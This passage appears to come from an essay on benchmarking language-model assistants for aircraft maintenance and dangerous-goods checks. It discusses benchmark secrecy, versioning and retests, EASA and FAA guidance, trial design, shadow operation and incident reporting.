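Thomas and colleagues say that the server will not expose the questions, but nobody can produce a model's answers without giving the model the questions. nuScenes, the self-driving benchmark they cite as a precedent, hides only the correct labels. Either users will see DGEval's questions, or NCB Hazcheck will have to run the models itself. It has already sent the questions to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to test their models, so secrecy also depends on how those companies handle customers' queries. The server should also limit the number of submissions, since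 a user who changed one answer at a time could work out the answer key from the scores.

Keeping a benchmark private makes its errors harder to find. Anyone can download Pre-Flight and compare a suspicious answer with the regulation, but outsiders have to trust DGEval's answer key. NCB Hazcheck's experts checked a random 22 of the questions generated from the Dangerous Goods List. Even if all 22 were right, the rule of three allows an error rate of up to about 13%. The true rate is probably lower, because the company drew the answers from its own curated database. But NCB Hazcheck also sells software that checks shipments against the code, which is another reason for an independent review.

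A maintenance benchmark could combine the two approaches. The builder would publish a practice set, keep a second set secret for scoring, and let engineers from a regulator or a rival company inspect the secret set under a confidentiality agreement. It would publish each secret set, with its answer key, when replacing it. It could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of each secret set in advance, so that outsiders could later confirm that nobody had altered the questions.

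### Versions and retests

A procedure for keeping scores current might run as follows:

1. The builder numbers each release and records its questions, key, scoring program and manual revisions. Correcting the key changes version 2.0 to 2.1, while replacing questions changes it to 3.0.
2. The tester records the exact model version, thinking setting, instructions, search index, date and number of questions scored. Pre-Flight shows why the last item matters. The leaderboard gives NVIDIA's Nemotron 76.8%, which no whole number of correct answers out of 300 can produce.
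3. When a manual or regulation changes, the builder finds the affected questions from their document references, corrects or retires them, and rescores every model.
4. When the model, instructions or search tool changes, the airline reruns the whole test and adds some unpublished questions. It compares the old and new systems question by question, because a gain of 2 points on 300 questions could consist of 20 new right answers and 14 new mistakes.
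5. If any new mistake is dangerous, the airline keeps the old system until an engineer has reviewed the case. Answers vary from run to run, so it repeats the critical questions several times.
6. The airline also retests every few months, in case the developer has changed the model without notice.

When the builder replaces many of a benchmark's questions, it should run at least two models on both the old and new versions. Otherwise nobody can tell whether a lower score on version 3.0 reflects a worse model or a harder test.

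### Binding rules

A high benchmark score does not relax any of the rules that bind maintenance organisations today, which concern people, documents and responsibility. European workshops must use current maintenance data, and only certifying staff may sign an aircraft back into service. In the United States, the FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in July 2024, holds companies responsible for their products and for demonstrating compliance "regardless of how those artifacts are created". An airline is therefore still responsible for a false statement in its records if a language model wrote it.

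The EU's AI Act is also binding. It has been in force since August 2024, and its obligations apply in stages. However, Article 108 amends the main EU aviation law so that the requirements for high-risk AI apply to aviation through its own rules, and EASA is still preparing the details.

### Proposals and guidance

In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in the areas of aviation that Article 108 identifies, and it intended to cover other areas later. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reported that a second proposal was due in 2026 to fit this general framework into the rules for each area. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that the first proposal leaves room for "controlled experimentation with AI in lower-risk areas". In September 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*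 (Ryan, 2026) reported that the agency was moving towards requirements for specific areas.

EASA (2026) also released a non-binding third issue of its AI concept paper for comment between June and August. The draft covers large language models, according to mefby's independent essay *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026). It would allow off-the-shelf models only after careful performance evaluation and within strict limits on the harm a failure could cause. A benchmark could form part of that evaluation.

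The most useful guidance for a maintenance assistant is in EASA's conference paper, which discusses AI tools used by approved organisations. A tool may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output in safety-related work without such verification, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists trustworthy AI tools as a separate strand of the agency's work for 2024–2027, so more detail may follow.

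The table applies this principle to four possible uses. The judgements are illustrative and do not come from EASA.

| Use | Independent check | What a benchmark score could support |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting practice questions for apprentices | An instructor checks every question | Choosing a model |
| Suggesting manual tasks | The technician opens the approved manual and confirms that the task applies | Choosing a model for a supervised trial |
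| Summarising a procedure for the technician to follow | None, unless the technician reads the full procedure | Rejecting weak models before a trial |
| Signing the release to service | Not applicable | Nothing, because only certifying staff may sign |

A technician can check a stated torque against the manual in seconds. Summaries are the hardest case because a technician can find a missing caution only by reading the whole task in the manual, which takes up most of the time the summary saved.

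The FAA's roadmap is a plan that mainly concerns AI in aircraft and related systems used in flight. On maintenance, it describes software that compares a component with a virtual model of it, but not assistants that answer technicians' questions. The FAA writes that "the types of evidence necessary to assure safety are not predetermined". A company could therefore offer benchmark results as evidence, but no particular score is guaranteed to be enough. For systems that do not keep learning in service, the roadmap requires safety assurance for each new version, which supports retesting after every model update.

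The FAA planned to draft two AI policies in late 2024 and to issue position papers on particular uses in early 2026. Its *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (2025) added guiding principles. In late September 2026, its *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* listed no drafts, but the planned papers may already have appeared in final form. An August policy from the U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) covers only the department's own use of AI.

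Neither the FAA's roadmap nor EASA's conference paper sets a pass mark for language models or gives specific rules for using them in maintenance. Industry standards may fill some of these gaps. According to workshop slides from ELISA (2026), an open-source project on safety-critical software, the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE planned to publish their aviation AI standard, ED-324/ARP6983, at the end of 2026. Such a standard is normally voluntary until a regulator accepts it as a way to comply.

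### Limits that the builders set

Brooker and Hughes restrict Pre-Flight to business operations that are not safety-critical, and warn that high accuracy does not mean a model is fit for deployment. They claim only that this kind of testing is a necessary step before responsible use, which is defensible. The restriction is hard to apply, because the questions cover fuelling, towing and the placing of safety cones. A manager who saw a high score on those subjects might easily use the model for work that Brooker and Hughes meant to exclude.

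Thomas and colleagues call DGEval a "safety assurance instrument" that organisations should reapply whenever models change, while trained staff keep the authority to approve decisions. They also state that none of the tested models is certified for operational decisions.

Repeating the test addresses the problem of outdated scores, but DGEval is still not enough for safety assurance, which the FAA defines as all the work needed to justify that the risks are acceptable. DGEval does not specify a use, estimate how often staff would catch errors, or set out what an organisation should do if a score falls from 90% to 87%. An organisation that adopts DGEval would have to settle these points before the first test. For example, it could decide to stop using the model for stowage questions whenever the stowage score falls below an agreed minimum.

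### Trials, supervised use and incident reports

An airline has to observe technicians at work to learn how many wrong answers they catch. Jo's trial with ten licensed technicians in Korea was a start, but it measured how often and how quickly they found a task in the manual, not whether they then did better maintenance.

A fuller trial could use faults planted on a training aircraft. The organisers would randomly assign technicians to work with or without the assistant, and examiners would inspect the work without knowing who had used the assistant. If technicians made serious mistakes on 10% of tasks without the assistant and 5% with it, the trial would need about 430 tasks in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would need more if each technician did several tasks, because results from the same technician would not be independent.

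The organisers should also plant errors, including omitted steps, in the assistant's output, and stop the technician before any harm results. If technicians missed 20 of 100 planted errors, the 95% interval for the share they miss would be about 12% to 28%. An airline could use that range instead of guessing how well its staff check the assistant's work.

Estimating the rate of rare errors requires more data than a trial can supply. Shadow use, in which the assistant answers real queries but technicians do not see the answers, can provide more. mefby reports that EASA's draft concept paper allows for "shadow operations" to gather real-world data. If engineers checked 300 randomly chosen answers a month and found no serious error in a year, the upper limit on the serious-error rate would be about 0.08%, or one in 1,200, by the rule of three. The count would have to start again after a model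 update, because the earlier answers came from a different system.

The airline could then let a small group of technicians see the answers, with a second person checking the work, and extend the trial if the results were good. EASA suggests that regulators ask how an organisation will detect declining performance, misuse, incidents and unexpected behaviour after deployment. To answer that, the airline needs a reporting system that records the query, the model version, the retrieved passages, the answer, what the technician did and who noticed any mistake.

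Reports should include mistakes that someone caught in time, since these are far more common than accidents and reveal the same weaknesses. Shipping already has some of this evidence. Thomas and colleagues write that NCB Hazcheck receives a growing number of requests to verify AI-generated answers about dangerous goods, and that guidance containing AI errors is circulating in professional forums. Such reports can't give an error rate, because people report only the mistakes they notice, so engineers would also need to keep checking a random sample of answers.
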